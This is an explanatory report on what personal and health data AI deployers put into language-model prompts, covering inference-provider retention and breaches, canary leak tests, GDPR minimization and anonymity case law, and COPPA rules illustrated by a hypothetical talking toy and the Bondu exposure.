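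OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025. The company returned to its usual deletion schedule but still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted evidence about copyright, but the sample presumably includes many people's health questions.

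The case is the best argument for ZDR. OpenAI could not hand over a prompt it had never stored, so a deployer with a ZDR agreement kept its users' data out of the dispute. If the agreement covers samples kept for testing, it also helps against thefts like the one at Together AI, where the outsider downloaded stored samples. It does not stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive.

### What each safeguard leaves exposed

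The simplest safeguard is a direct contract with a large provider. This removes the gateway and the reseller, along with the risk that a request ends up on somebody's home computer. Dragos considers this the option with the least exposure when another company runs the model. The provider can still suffer a breach, share data under its own agreements or receive a court order. Salesforce relies on such contracts for its AI agents.

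A direct contract can also cost more and tie the deployer to one company. A deployer that keeps using a gateway can at least restrict where its requests go. OpenRouter lets developers limit a request to ZDR endpoints. A separate setting can exclude providers that may store data, but it allows them by default. Opting out of training doesn't exclude providers that keep prompts for other reasons.

These settings protect data only if providers keep their promises, so a deployer needs a way to check that they do. It can plant its own canaries in a small share of its traffic and treat any use of one as a breach, as Dragos recommends. It can also ask for an independent audit of what the provider writes to disk. A ZDR promise that has passed such checks deserves more trust than a label on a list, although an intruder could still get into the provider's systems later.

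Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the provider's staff. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's memory so that the server's operator can't read it while the program runs. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it is running, and the deployer can check that statement before sending anything. Maria would then rely on a technical barrier instead of a contractual promise not to look.

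The software inside the protected environment still has to read her prompt, so a flaw in that software can let an intruder read it too. On November 8, an intruder breached NEAR AI, which sells this kind of protection, through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on one server while it was processing them, including requests in confidential mode.

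NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened its stored private chats, but the intruder did download account details for about 100 users and data, including chat history, from 18 older agents that ran outside the protected environment. The incident shows that a deployer has to trust the inference software as well as the processor, and that parts of a product sold as confidential may lack that protection. It does not show that the encryption failed.

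Self-hosting removes the outside provider altogether, because the deployer runs an open model on its own machines. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, but Dragos adds that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. If Maria's deployer has 100,000 users who each generate 40 calls a day, it has to answer about 46 calls per second on average, far more than one small machine is likely to manage. If it hosted only the five daily calls that involve a change of medicine, it would need to answer about six per second. (A small model on Maria's own phone avoids the server too, at the price of weaker answers.)

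The deployer also takes over the provider's security work. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which required authentication. This suggests that many people who set up such servers skip a basic precaution, but it isn't a failure rate for companies, since some of the endpoints may belong to hobbyists with nothing to protect.

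Attackers also target gateways that deployers run themselves. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including some in which intruders exploited the gateway software LiteLLM and stole credentials. A health startup with three engineers might well protect Maria's prompts less effectively than a large provider would. Self-hosting is a much better choice for a hospital that already has a security team and its own servers.

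### How minimization limits a breach

None of these safeguards stops everyone from reading the prompt, so its contents still matter. Suppose an intruder copies a provider's traffic for an hour and catches one of Maria's eight daily sessions. With full-profile prompting, the intruder gets all twelve facts from her first call. With a gate that fetches two facts in six of the eight sessions, the intruder gets either two facts or none, plus whatever Maria typed. If the deployer also replaces her name with a placeholder, the intruder may learn that someone is allergic to penicillin but not who.

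The advantage shrinks if the intruder stays for months, as some in Dragos's test did. Eventually Maria will ask about a missed dose, a new antibiotic and a low mood, and the gate will have sent all four of her health facts. It will never send her insurance number or her employer's name, because no task requires them. Retrieval therefore protects her health facts mainly against short breaches, while removing the identifiers protects those against long breaches too.

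### What fake credentials reveal about health data

Dragos planted credentials because thieves use them, and using them leaves a trace. But someone who reads that Maria has a history of depression can remember it, sell it or ignore it without any log recording that. Planted credentials can therefore show that people outside the intended route obtained a prompt, but if nobody uses the credentials, that is poor evidence that nobody obtained it.

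Suppose a deployer sends a provider 10,000 prompts with canaries and nobody uses one. The deployer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts lead to someone using a canary. But if people try only one in 20 of the keys they obtain, up to 60 in 10,000 prompts could have leaked. The experiment sets no upper limit on the leak rate for facts that nobody has reason to test.

How often a deployer sends canaries also matters. If an intruder copies traffic for two separate hours in a month, a deployer that sends one canary a day, at a random time, has only about an 8% chance that the intruder copies one. Sending one every 20 minutes makes this certain. OpenRouter's plan to test continuously is therefore more useful than an annual check would be.

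In other respects the test may exaggerate the danger to health data. Software that scans for links or keys can extract them and discard the rest of the prompt, which is roughly what MiniMax says it did. A thief looking for AWS keys may also ignore a pill reminder. The late October breach is stronger evidence than an opened link, because the intruder took every request that Dragos sent in those periods. Anyone who copies all the traffic gets any diagnoses in it along with the keys.

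The three breaches don't give a breach rate either. To estimate one, researchers would need to know how many providers they had tested, how much traffic they had sent to each and for how long. A deployer that uses a single large provider under a direct contract can't assume its risk is similar to that of a deployer using an obscure reseller.

A better test for health data would use invented patients, each with a working email address and phone number that appear nowhere else. Half, chosen at random, would have diabetes, and the prompts would otherwise be the same. If strangers contacted the patients, someone must have obtained the prompts. If those with diabetes received more offers for glucose monitors than the others, someone must also have used the diagnosis. Researchers could run the same test through a direct contract, a gateway and a marketplace to compare them.

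Even this test would miss a person who reads a prompt and does nothing with it. Detecting that would require an independent auditor to inspect the provider's servers and establish what data they store, who has opened it and where they forward requests. If a year of continuous canary tests and an audit both found no problems, a deployer would have fairly good grounds for sending Maria's allergy to that provider with every medical question. The evidence against unvetted resellers is already strong enough that deployers should send them no health facts.

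## What European data protection law requires

Even if Maria's deployer has a sound contract with an inference provider that honors it, the GDPR still requires the deployer to justify what it puts in her prompts. The regulation supports two views of how much justification is needed.

If the law is read as applying data minimization to the product as a whole, a deployer that lawfully collected the twelve facts about Maria may put them all in a prompt, provided they serve the assistant's purpose and the contracts and security are sound. If it is read as applying to each prompt, every insertion of a fact is processing that must be necessary. A deployer that sends the full profile 40 times a day would then have to justify 480 insertions a day, rather than justifying each of the twelve facts once.

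### Whether each prompt needs its own justification

The product-wide reading has good support in the text of the GDPR. The regulation defines processing as an "operation or set of operations", so a deployer can treat everything the assistant does for Maria as one set. Under Article 5, necessity depends on the purpose of the processing, and a deployer whose purpose is safe help with medicines has a plausible use for all her health facts. Article 5 also requires data to be adequate, and an assistant that discusses amoxicillin without knowing about her allergy has inadequate data. Similarly, a doctor who opens a patient's record to treat a sprained ankle doesn't have to justify seeing each entry.

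The prompt-by-prompt reading relies on the same definition, which lists retrieval, use and disclosure by transmission as examples of processing. A deployer does all three whenever it builds a prompt from a stored profile and sends it to a provider. Article 25 also requires companies to process, by default, only the data necessary for "each specific purpose", and this limit covers the extent of the processing as well as the amount collected. A morning reminder and a question about an antibiotic arguably have different purposes, even within one product.

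Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the stricter view. In *Mousse* (January 2025), a French railway company required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket so that it could personalize its messages. The court pointed out that the company could use a neutral greeting instead. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), the court held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Neither case involved a language model, and a deployer could argue that neither judgment covers its prompts, because *Mousse* was about collecting a detail rather than reusing one, and *Schrems* was about advertising, whereas Maria asked for help with her medicines.

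The court's usual test of necessity is whether a company could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. A retrieval gate that misses the need for private facts as often as SP-Mem's did is less effective than sending the allergy with every medical question, so the deployer can defend sending it. The deployer can't defend sending the insurance number this way, because leaving it out makes no answer worse.

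The choice between the readings therefore matters most for health facts in routine calls, such as a diagnosis included in a request to write "Time for your morning tablet". The prompt-by-prompt reading fits Article 25 better, and a cautious deployer should plan for it. Article 5 also requires the deployer to demonstrate compliance. Test results showing which facts improve which answers would be much better evidence than a general statement that personalization is useful.

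### The main duties, applied to Maria's profile

Purpose limitation restricts what a deployer can do with facts it already has. Unless the deployer has a person's consent for a new use, it generally has to consider how closely that use relates to the original one, how sensitive the data are and what the consequences for the person might be. Maria's pharmacy recorded her metformin dose to dispense the drug, and reminding her to take it is close to that purpose. If she mentioned her depression during a bad night and the assistant saved it, using that fact to choose a tone for every later message would be hard to justify.

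Article 5 also limits storage to the time the purpose requires, without setting a number of days. The deployer needs to keep a record of Maria's allergy for as long as it advises her on medicines, but that doesn't justify keeping every prompt that included the allergy.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6. The obvious one is the contract with Maria, but the Court of Justice interprets that basis narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service the user had contracted for. Consent is another basis. A third is legitimate interests, for which the deployer must show that the processing is necessary for a genuine interest and that Maria's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

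Processing health data also requires an exception under Article 9, and a contract with the user isn't one. An app like Maria's would realistically need her explicit consent to a stated purpose. A clinic could instead rely on the exception for health care provided under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy, but a startup without clinicians probably couldn't. The category of health data is broad. The Court of Justice held in October 2024 that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies reveals health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription, and a metformin dose reveals at least as much.

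The table applies the stricter reading to the twelve facts. The legal bases are plausible, but a lawyer who knew the product might choose others.

| Facts | Plausible basis for storing them | Case for putting them in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, metformin dose, penicillin allergy | Explicit consent | Strong for questions about medicines, weak for routine reminders |
| Past depression | Explicit consent to a specific use | Strong for questions about mood, weak elsewhere |
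| Name, age | Contract | A placeholder and an age range usually suffice |
| Waking time | Contract | Weak, because ordinary code sets the reminder |
| Address, phone number, insurance number | Contract, if the deployer delivers, calls or bills | Very weak |
| Employer | None obvious | None, and the deployer should probably delete it |
| Daughter's name | Legitimate interests | Weak, because a placeholder works in messages to her |

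The daughter has rights of her own. A company that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes normally has to inform that person, unless an exception applies, such as when doing so would take disproportionate effort. Storing fewer facts about relatives is much easier than working out how to notify them all.

In most of these products, the deployer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The inference provider is a processor, acting on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to the controller's instructions, and the processor needs authorization before it brings in another company. A gateway that forwards personal data to a marketplace without telling the deployer, as one did with Dragos's test prompts, would break that rule. A provider that uses prompts for its own purposes becomes a controller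 for that use and needs its own legal basis.

Article 35 requires a company to write an impact assessment, which analyzes the risks to the people concerned, before it begins processing that is likely to create a high risk. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so an assistant with 100,000 diabetic users should have an impact assessment.

The rules on transfers apply when a deployer sends personal data in prompts outside the European Economic Area. A European deployer can send personal data to an American company certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. For a provider in a country without such an arrangement, such as China, the deployer usually relies on standard contractual clauses and has to check whether local law would undermine them, which it can't do for a reseller it doesn't know about.

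### How the three designs fare

Full-profile prompting is the hardest design to defend under Article 25 because it sends everything by default. A deployer could greatly improve its position by removing the identifiers and sending the health facts only with medical questions. It could then defend what remains with the concrete argument that a gate might miss the allergy.

Retrieval on demand fits the law more naturally. A table of permitted fields links each fact to a purpose, so it serves as a record of the deployer's reasoning. If the gate runs on a hosted model, the deployer needs a separate justification for sending it the whole profile.

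On-device redaction does the most to limit what other companies receive. Articles 25 and 32 (on security) both list pseudonymization as a suitable measure. But moving the filter or even the whole profile to Maria's phone doesn't necessarily end the deployer's duties, because a company that determines the purposes and means of processing can be a controller without having access to the data.

### When a redacted prompt is still personal data

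If a redacted prompt were anonymous for the inference provider, the GDPR would not apply to what the provider does with it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on September 4, 2025.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. It labelled each comment with a random 33-character code and kept the data linking the codes to people. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute went to court.

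The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarizes the judges' three conclusions. A personal opinion relates to its author, without further analysis of its content. Pseudonymized data are not always personal data for everyone, because the pseudonyms may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them later. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

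Maria's deployer knows who she is when it collects facts about her, so it has to tell her which companies, or at least which kinds of company, will receive them. Replacing her name with a placeholder later doesn't remove that duty.

It is harder to settle whether the redacted prompt is personal data for the provider. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) identifies two conditions in the judgment for pseudonymized data not to be personal for the recipient. The recipient must be unable to undo the pseudonymization, and the pseudonymization must actually prevent the recipient from identifying the person by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. If identification by such means can't be ruled out, the data are personal for the recipient.

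A provider that doesn't have the deployer's table of placeholders could meet the first condition, but the prompt might still fail the second if, for example, it gives Maria's exact age and town along with her diabetes and allergy.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes a stricter position in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). When a company processes data on a controller's behalf, the EDPB assesses identifiability from the controller's perspective, so data that are personal for the controller are also personal for the processor. The EDPB reasons that a controller could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the processing.

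Maria's deployer has her profile and can tell which prompt is hers. If the provider is the deployer's processor, the EDPB would therefore treat even a well-redacted prompt as personal data in the provider's hands. The deployer would still need a processor contract and have to follow the transfer rules.

The Court of Justice has not confirmed this. The EDPS argued that Deloitte was a processor and that the court should not assess Deloitte's position separately from the SRB's. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the court declined to examine this argument because it could decide the appeal without it. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the EDPB's position striking for that reason. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on October 30, 2026, and the EDPB could still change them.

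If the provider instead uses prompts for its own purposes, the EDPB would assess what the provider itself could reasonably do to identify Maria. Several parts of the draft would make anonymity difficult to establish:

- Identifying someone means distinguishing her from others in a way that allows different treatment, and it doesn't require a name. In the EDPB's example, an advertising company recognizes people across websites by a code derived from their devices. A filter that replaces "Maria" with the same substitute 40 times a day creates a similar code.
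- The relevant means include web searches and services the recipient could hire, as well as their cost. The few dollars per attempt that Lermen and colleagues spent on their AI agent are hardly a disproportionate expense.
- A company can't rely much on having no motive to identify people, since motives are hard to prove and can change. Contractual bans also count for less than legal ones, according to Inside Privacy.
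- The people who might identify her can include criminals and rogue employees. Past breaches in comparable situations are evidence that a legal ban doesn't stop them, and the thefts from inference providers in 2026 seem to be exactly that kind of evidence.

Data can count as anonymous if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. A short question about an antibiotic might therefore qualify if no account, location or persistent identifier is attached. Anonymity would matter most for transfers abroad. Stalla-Bourdillon explains that the transfer restrictions don't apply if the data are anonymous for the foreign recipient, although the sender would probably still need a contract to keep them anonymous. A deployer that relied on this would need every prompt it sent to be anonymous, and its filter might miss details such as surnames.

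### What regulators have said about memory and agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has given some of the most detailed advice. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is for organizations that use AI agents to process personal data. The AEPD wants an agent to collect only the data "strictly necessary for the processing it supports" and to minimize data at every stage, including memory and reasoning. It warns developers against giving agents a "default memory" of unnecessary data.

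The AEPD considers processing excessive when, for example, an organization brings data into an agent's inference or actions that the agent should not take into account. This nearly settles the dispute over prompts, because a regulator who takes this view could find a prompt excessive even if the deployer had collected every fact in it lawfully. However, the guidance is general, and the AEPD was not addressing a particular product or the exact wording of Article 25.

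The AEPD also compares ways to organize memory, ranging from a single store where the agent chooses what to use to memory separated by activity, case and user. It accepts arrangements in between, but wants at least the memory for different activities kept separate. For Maria's deployer, this would mean keeping billing data such as her insurance number out of the memory that the assistant uses to discuss medicines.

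Logs are also a kind of memory. The AEPD warns that an outside language model can accumulate information about people from many different activities through its logs. It also says developers must design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights to see, correct and erase their data. If Maria asks the deployer to erase the record of her depression, deleting it from her profile isn't enough, because it may also be in old conversations, summaries and the provider's stored requests. With full-profile prompting, a provider that kept requests for 30 days would have 1,200 copies of it.

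As a minimum security measure, the AEPD recommends the rule of two. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision: read text from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive data and act by itself. Maria's assistant would do all three if it read a web page she pasted in, had her health facts and could text her daughter. Asking Maria to approve each text message would satisfy the rule.

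The AEPD doesn't think that every agent needs an impact assessment, but it recommends reviewing an existing one when a company adds an agent to the process. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes more broadly from the guidance that adding an agent will often change the processing enough that a company should reassess its compliance. A deployer that adds long-term memory to an existing pill reminder, for example, shouldn't assume that its old paperwork covers the new feature.

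Other authorities have said less about stored profiles. The joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities issued guidance in October 2025 on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to a prompt. The conference accepts that this can make answers more accurate, but the usual rules still apply to personal data in the documents. France's authority, the CNIL, completed a series of AI recommendations in July 2025, mostly about developing models. The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymization in January 2025 and was still working on them after the SRB judgment, according to its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026).

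The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and EU judgments made after Brexit don't bind its courts. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), analyzed AI agents before the AEPD did. Its January 2026 report warned about companies defining an agent's purposes too broadly and agents processing more personal information than an instruction requires. The report explores future risks and isn't formal guidance. The ICO reaches the same result as the EDPB on redacted data. Its anonymization guidance allows a company to judge whether data is anonymous from the recipient's perspective only if the recipient isn't the company's processor or joint controller.

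### Enforcement so far

The best-known European penalty involving a persona-based chatbot concerns Replika, a virtual companion app. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined its American developer, Luka, €5 million. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data by February 2023, when the authority first ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It also found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that the app had no way to verify ages, even though the company said it excluded minors. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

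A companion app invites people to disclose their moods, relationships and health, so the case involved much the same information that an assistant's memory holds. But the Garante fined Luka for more basic failures than putting too much in a prompt. The decision shows that a deployer must establish a legal basis before launch. It gives little guidance on how many facts a companion may receive with each message.

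In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. The app collected users' messages and uploaded files, and Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had adequate protection in China. A European deployer that sends prompts to a Chinese provider, directly or through a gateway, faces the same problem unless the data are anonymous for every company that receives them.

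Breaches of the basic principles, including data minimization, can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small deployer, an order to stop processing could be worse, since it would shut down the product.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymized data would no longer count as personal data for an organization without the means to identify the person. Companies could also rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions.

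The first change would have helped inference providers that receive only placeholders, but the member states rejected it in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21. White reports that the EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's definition, which the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

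The change on legitimate interests survived in some form. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that the member states had moved it from an article to a recital, which is explanatory text with less legal force, but the October position includes an article again. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner whose group, noyb, published *AI*, called the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans". His group argues that the article would automatically make processing "in the context of AI" lawful and adds no real safeguards.

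Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the change more moderately, as confirming that companies can use Article 6 when they have a legitimate interest, while people keep the right to object. Under either description, the change could make it easier for Maria's deployer to justify using her name or waking time, but it would help much less with her health data. A legal basis under Article 6 doesn't remove the need for an exception under Article 9, or the separate duty to minimize data. The industry letter refers to a new exception for sensitive data, but only for "incidental and residual" data in AI development. Data about Maria's diabetes is neither, since the app reminds her to take metformin.

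None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree on its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. Until they adopt one, deployers have to follow the existing GDPR.

### Questions for the courts

The Court of Justice has apparently not decided whether a deployer must justify each fact in each prompt. A complaint could raise the question. Maria could use her right of access to request the prompts that mention her, find her insurance number in thousands of them and complain to her national authority. If the deployer challenged the authority's decision, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the assistant's purpose is to help with medicines in general or to do the particular task in each request.

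That case could also test the argument about missed allergies. The deployer would have to show that a gate was less effective than the full profile, and the authority could answer that sending only the health facts would have been just as effective. The Court of Justice has not had to weigh a slightly higher risk of dangerous advice against far fewer disclosures.

Suppose a provider copied redacted prompts to a country without adequate protection and argued that they were anonymous in its hands. The court would have to decide whether anonymity can be judged from a processor's own perspective, a question it left open in *EDPS v SRB*. If it can, good redaction could take some prompts outside the GDPR for the provider. If the court agrees with the EDPB, redaction alone could never do so when the deployer knows its users.

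## What United States law requires for children's and health data

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so two deployers can send a model the same prompt and have very different legal duties. For user profiles, the most important rules protect children under 13 and the health records held by clinics, pharmacies and insurers. Some states have passed laws that cover some of what federal law leaves out, and statutes in Washington and Maryland come closer than any federal rule to regulating what goes into a prompt.

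### The federal rule on children's data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, applies the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 through the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, whose current text is in the eCFR. The rule covers commercial online services directed to children under 13. It covers general services, such as an ordinary chatbot, only when the company actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

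To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers factors such as its subject, characters, music and marketing. In 2025 the agency added user reviews and the age of users on similar services, and the law firm Venable (2025) warns that this may make coverage harder to predict. A talking plush toy is an easy case, since the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* lists connected toys among the services that COPPA applies to. The guide gives the staff's views and doesn't bind the agency.

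Some details count as personal information by themselves, including a full name, a street address, a photo, a recording of the child's voice and a device's serial number. Any other fact about the child or her parents counts once the company collects it from her online and combines it with one of those identifiers. A toy's account nearly always includes a serial number, so the rule covers practically everything a child tells the toy about herself.

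Before collecting any of this, the company has to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent, for example through a signed form, a card payment or a video call with trained staff. A company that doesn't disclose children's data to third parties can use a simpler method, such as a text message followed by a confirmation. An exception covers voice recordings that a service uses only to answer a child's request and then deletes immediately. It applies only if the service collects no other personal information, so a company whose toy stores personal details about a child still needs consent.

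Section 312.7 of the rule is the closest COPPA comes to data minimization. It bars a company from requiring a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the latest amendments, describes this as an outright ban on collecting more than is reasonably necessary, even with a parent's consent.

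The ban applies to collection, but a prompt uses data that the company already has. During the latest revision, the nonprofit Mental Health America asked the FTC to prohibit companies from using a child's data unless the use was reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the data was collected. The FTC left section 312.7 unchanged and argued that new requirements on notice and retention would provide some of the same benefits. Under COPPA, a company that lawfully collected the name of a child's school doesn't have to show that each prompt needs it. That would be hard to show under Article 25 of the GDPR.

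### What changed in 2025

The amendments took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. They require separate parental consent for disclosing a child's personal information to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. A parent can consent to collection and disclosure in one session, but consent to disclosure has to be a distinct choice.

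The FTC considers a disclosure integral if it is necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for. Disclosures made in exchange for payment, for advertising, or to train or develop AI are not integral. A toy maker that lets its inference provider train on children's conversations therefore needs a parent to agree specifically to that training.

The company's online notice must identify the third parties that receive children's data. The company must also obtain written assurance that another company will protect the data before letting it handle them. The FTC accepts an email or a vendor's standard terms as assurance, so the assurance may be weaker than a negotiated contract. The company also needs a written security program with a risk assessment at least once a year.

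The amended rule forbids companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely and requires them to publish a policy with a timeframe for deletion. The FTC rejected game companies' request to keep scores and purchases permanently. It allows a company to keep data for a set period after the child last used the service, and to list personalization as one of its purposes. A toy maker can probably keep data about a child for as long as she plays with the toy, provided that it deletes the data on schedule afterwards. The rule therefore limits the retention period more than the amount of data the maker can keep.

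### A toy that knows Nora's family

In a hypothetical example, seven-year-old Nora Reyes owns a talking fox named Pip. Pip's persona configuration reads: "You are Pip, a cheerful fox. You are talking to Nora Reyes, born May 3, 2019, who goes to Hillside Elementary and has two brothers, Leo and Sam." Pip's maker sends this configuration to an inference provider with everything Nora says.

COPPA's coverage of these facts depends on who supplied them, because the rule covers only information collected online from children, according to the FTC staff's guide. It applies if Nora told Pip about her school, but not if her father typed it into the toy's phone app. This is strange, since the same sentence reaches the same provider either way. The maker is still subject to COPPA because Nora's voice and everything she tells Pip come from her, and she will probably mention her school and her brothers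 eventually.

The maker therefore needs her father's consent to collect data in any case. The maker may also need his separate consent to send the data to an inference provider, though there are two arguments that it doesn't.

One is that the provider isn't a third party. The definition excludes companies that support a service's internal operations and use the data for nothing else. Internal operations include keeping the service working and personalizing its content, which is roughly what the model does for Pip. But the rule also forbids using information collected for internal operations "to amass a profile on a specific individual", except as those operations specifically permit. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff's guide, personalization was meant to cover preferences such as game scores and character choices. A growing file on Nora's family goes well beyond such preferences.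 However, in the latest revision of the rule, the FTC declined a request from a group of state attorneys general to limit personalization to choices that users make themselves.

The other argument is that the disclosure is integral, because Pip can't talk without a model. A legal article on Mondaq gives content delivery and safety monitoring as examples of integral disclosures, although the rule contains no such list. The argument works well for the words Nora has just spoken, but less well for the name of her school, which Pip doesn't need in order to tell her a story.

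The rule's wording supports both readings. The consent section exempts a disclosure that is integral, so the maker could treat the whole prompt as one disclosure. The notice section lets parents refuse disclosure to third parties "except to the extent" that it is integral, which suggests dividing the prompt into the parts Pip needs and the parts it doesn't. The second reading would in effect require makers to minimize every prompt they send to a third party.

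The maker probably doesn't need separate consent if its contract bars the provider from training on the prompts or otherwise reusing them, but it does if the contract allows training. The first argument also helps the maker more than the second. A maker that relies on the second can't use the cheap email or text method to obtain consent, because an integral disclosure still counts as a disclosure.

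A more careful configuration would avoid most of the dispute.

| Fact | What Pip might need it for | What the maker could send |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Greeting Nora | First name or a placeholder |
| Birth date | Choosing suitable words, wishing her a happy birthday | "Seven years old", with ordinary code adding a birthday message once a year |
| School | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Brothers' names | Following a story about Leo | Placeholders, when she mentions her family |

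If Pip calls the model 100 times a day with the original sentence, it sends five facts each time, counting each brother separately, for a total of 500 a day. Sending only Nora's first name and age reduces the total to 200, and neither fact identifies her by itself.

Placeholders work only if the provider receives text. Some voice models take audio directly, so the provider gets a recording of Nora's voice. That recording is itself personal information, and it includes the name "Leo" whenever she says it. To prevent this, the maker would have to first convert her speech to text on the toy or on its own server.

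### The Bondu exposure

In January 2026, the security researcher Joseph Thacker looked into a real toy much like Pip because a neighbor had ordered two from a company called Bondu and wanted to know if they were safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes how a colleague of his found the address of Bondu's internal administration panel in the technical settings of the company's service. Anyone with a Google account could log in to the panel.

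The two researchers could read every conversation children had had with the toy, tens of thousands of sessions in all. They could also see each child's name, birth date, relatives' names, likes and dislikes, and the goals parents had set. Through the panel, they could also control the toys' software. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing an ID number.

The toy used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. As far as the researchers could tell, Bondu's server used full-profile prompting, putting the child's profile and previous conversations into the prompt.

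Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report, a little over two hours after the researchers' first email, and fixed the known flaws by the next day. According to its logs, nobody else had gained unauthorized access. The company automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, so the children's words were exposed mainly as text.

The data were exposed in the deployer's own storage, not by a model or an inference provider, so the panel would have shown just as much if Bondu had replaced every name with a placeholder before calling GPT-5. Shorter retention would have helped much more, because a maker that deletes transcripts after 30 days instead of a year holds about 92% fewer at any moment, assuming steady use. But a toy that reads old conversations before each answer gives its maker a reason to keep them, so the design of the prompt still affected how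 much data could be exposed.

COPPA already required reasonable security and limited retention at the time of the exposure, so the company may have violated the rule. The flaws alone don't prove a violation, because the test is whether the company's procedures were reasonable. The deadline for the more specific security duties came three months later.

### Enforcement on toys and companions

The FTC has examined AI companions mainly by gathering information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they do with the personal information people reveal in conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

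That month the government also brought a COPPA case against Apitor, which makes robot toys for children. The FTC alleged that outside software in Apitor's phone app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The case did not involve a chatbot, but AI toys also have companion apps, and Amir (2026) reports similar concerns about them in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*. The need for separate consent is much clearer for a tracker that serves advertisers than for an inference provider.

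The staff's guide gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation, and Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* reports one of the biggest COPPA recoveries ever. None of these cases established how much information about a child a company may put in a prompt.

States have been more active on what happens to stored conversations. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company held private conversations with children and adults, some of them about mental health. Character.AI said in December that the winning bidder would not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. If the company had deleted old chats on a schedule, there would have been far fewer conversations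 to dispute in the sale.

*Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a blog post on toynews-online.biz, reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1. If that is right, Pip's maker could not sell the toy there, however few personal details its prompts contained.

### When HIPAA applies

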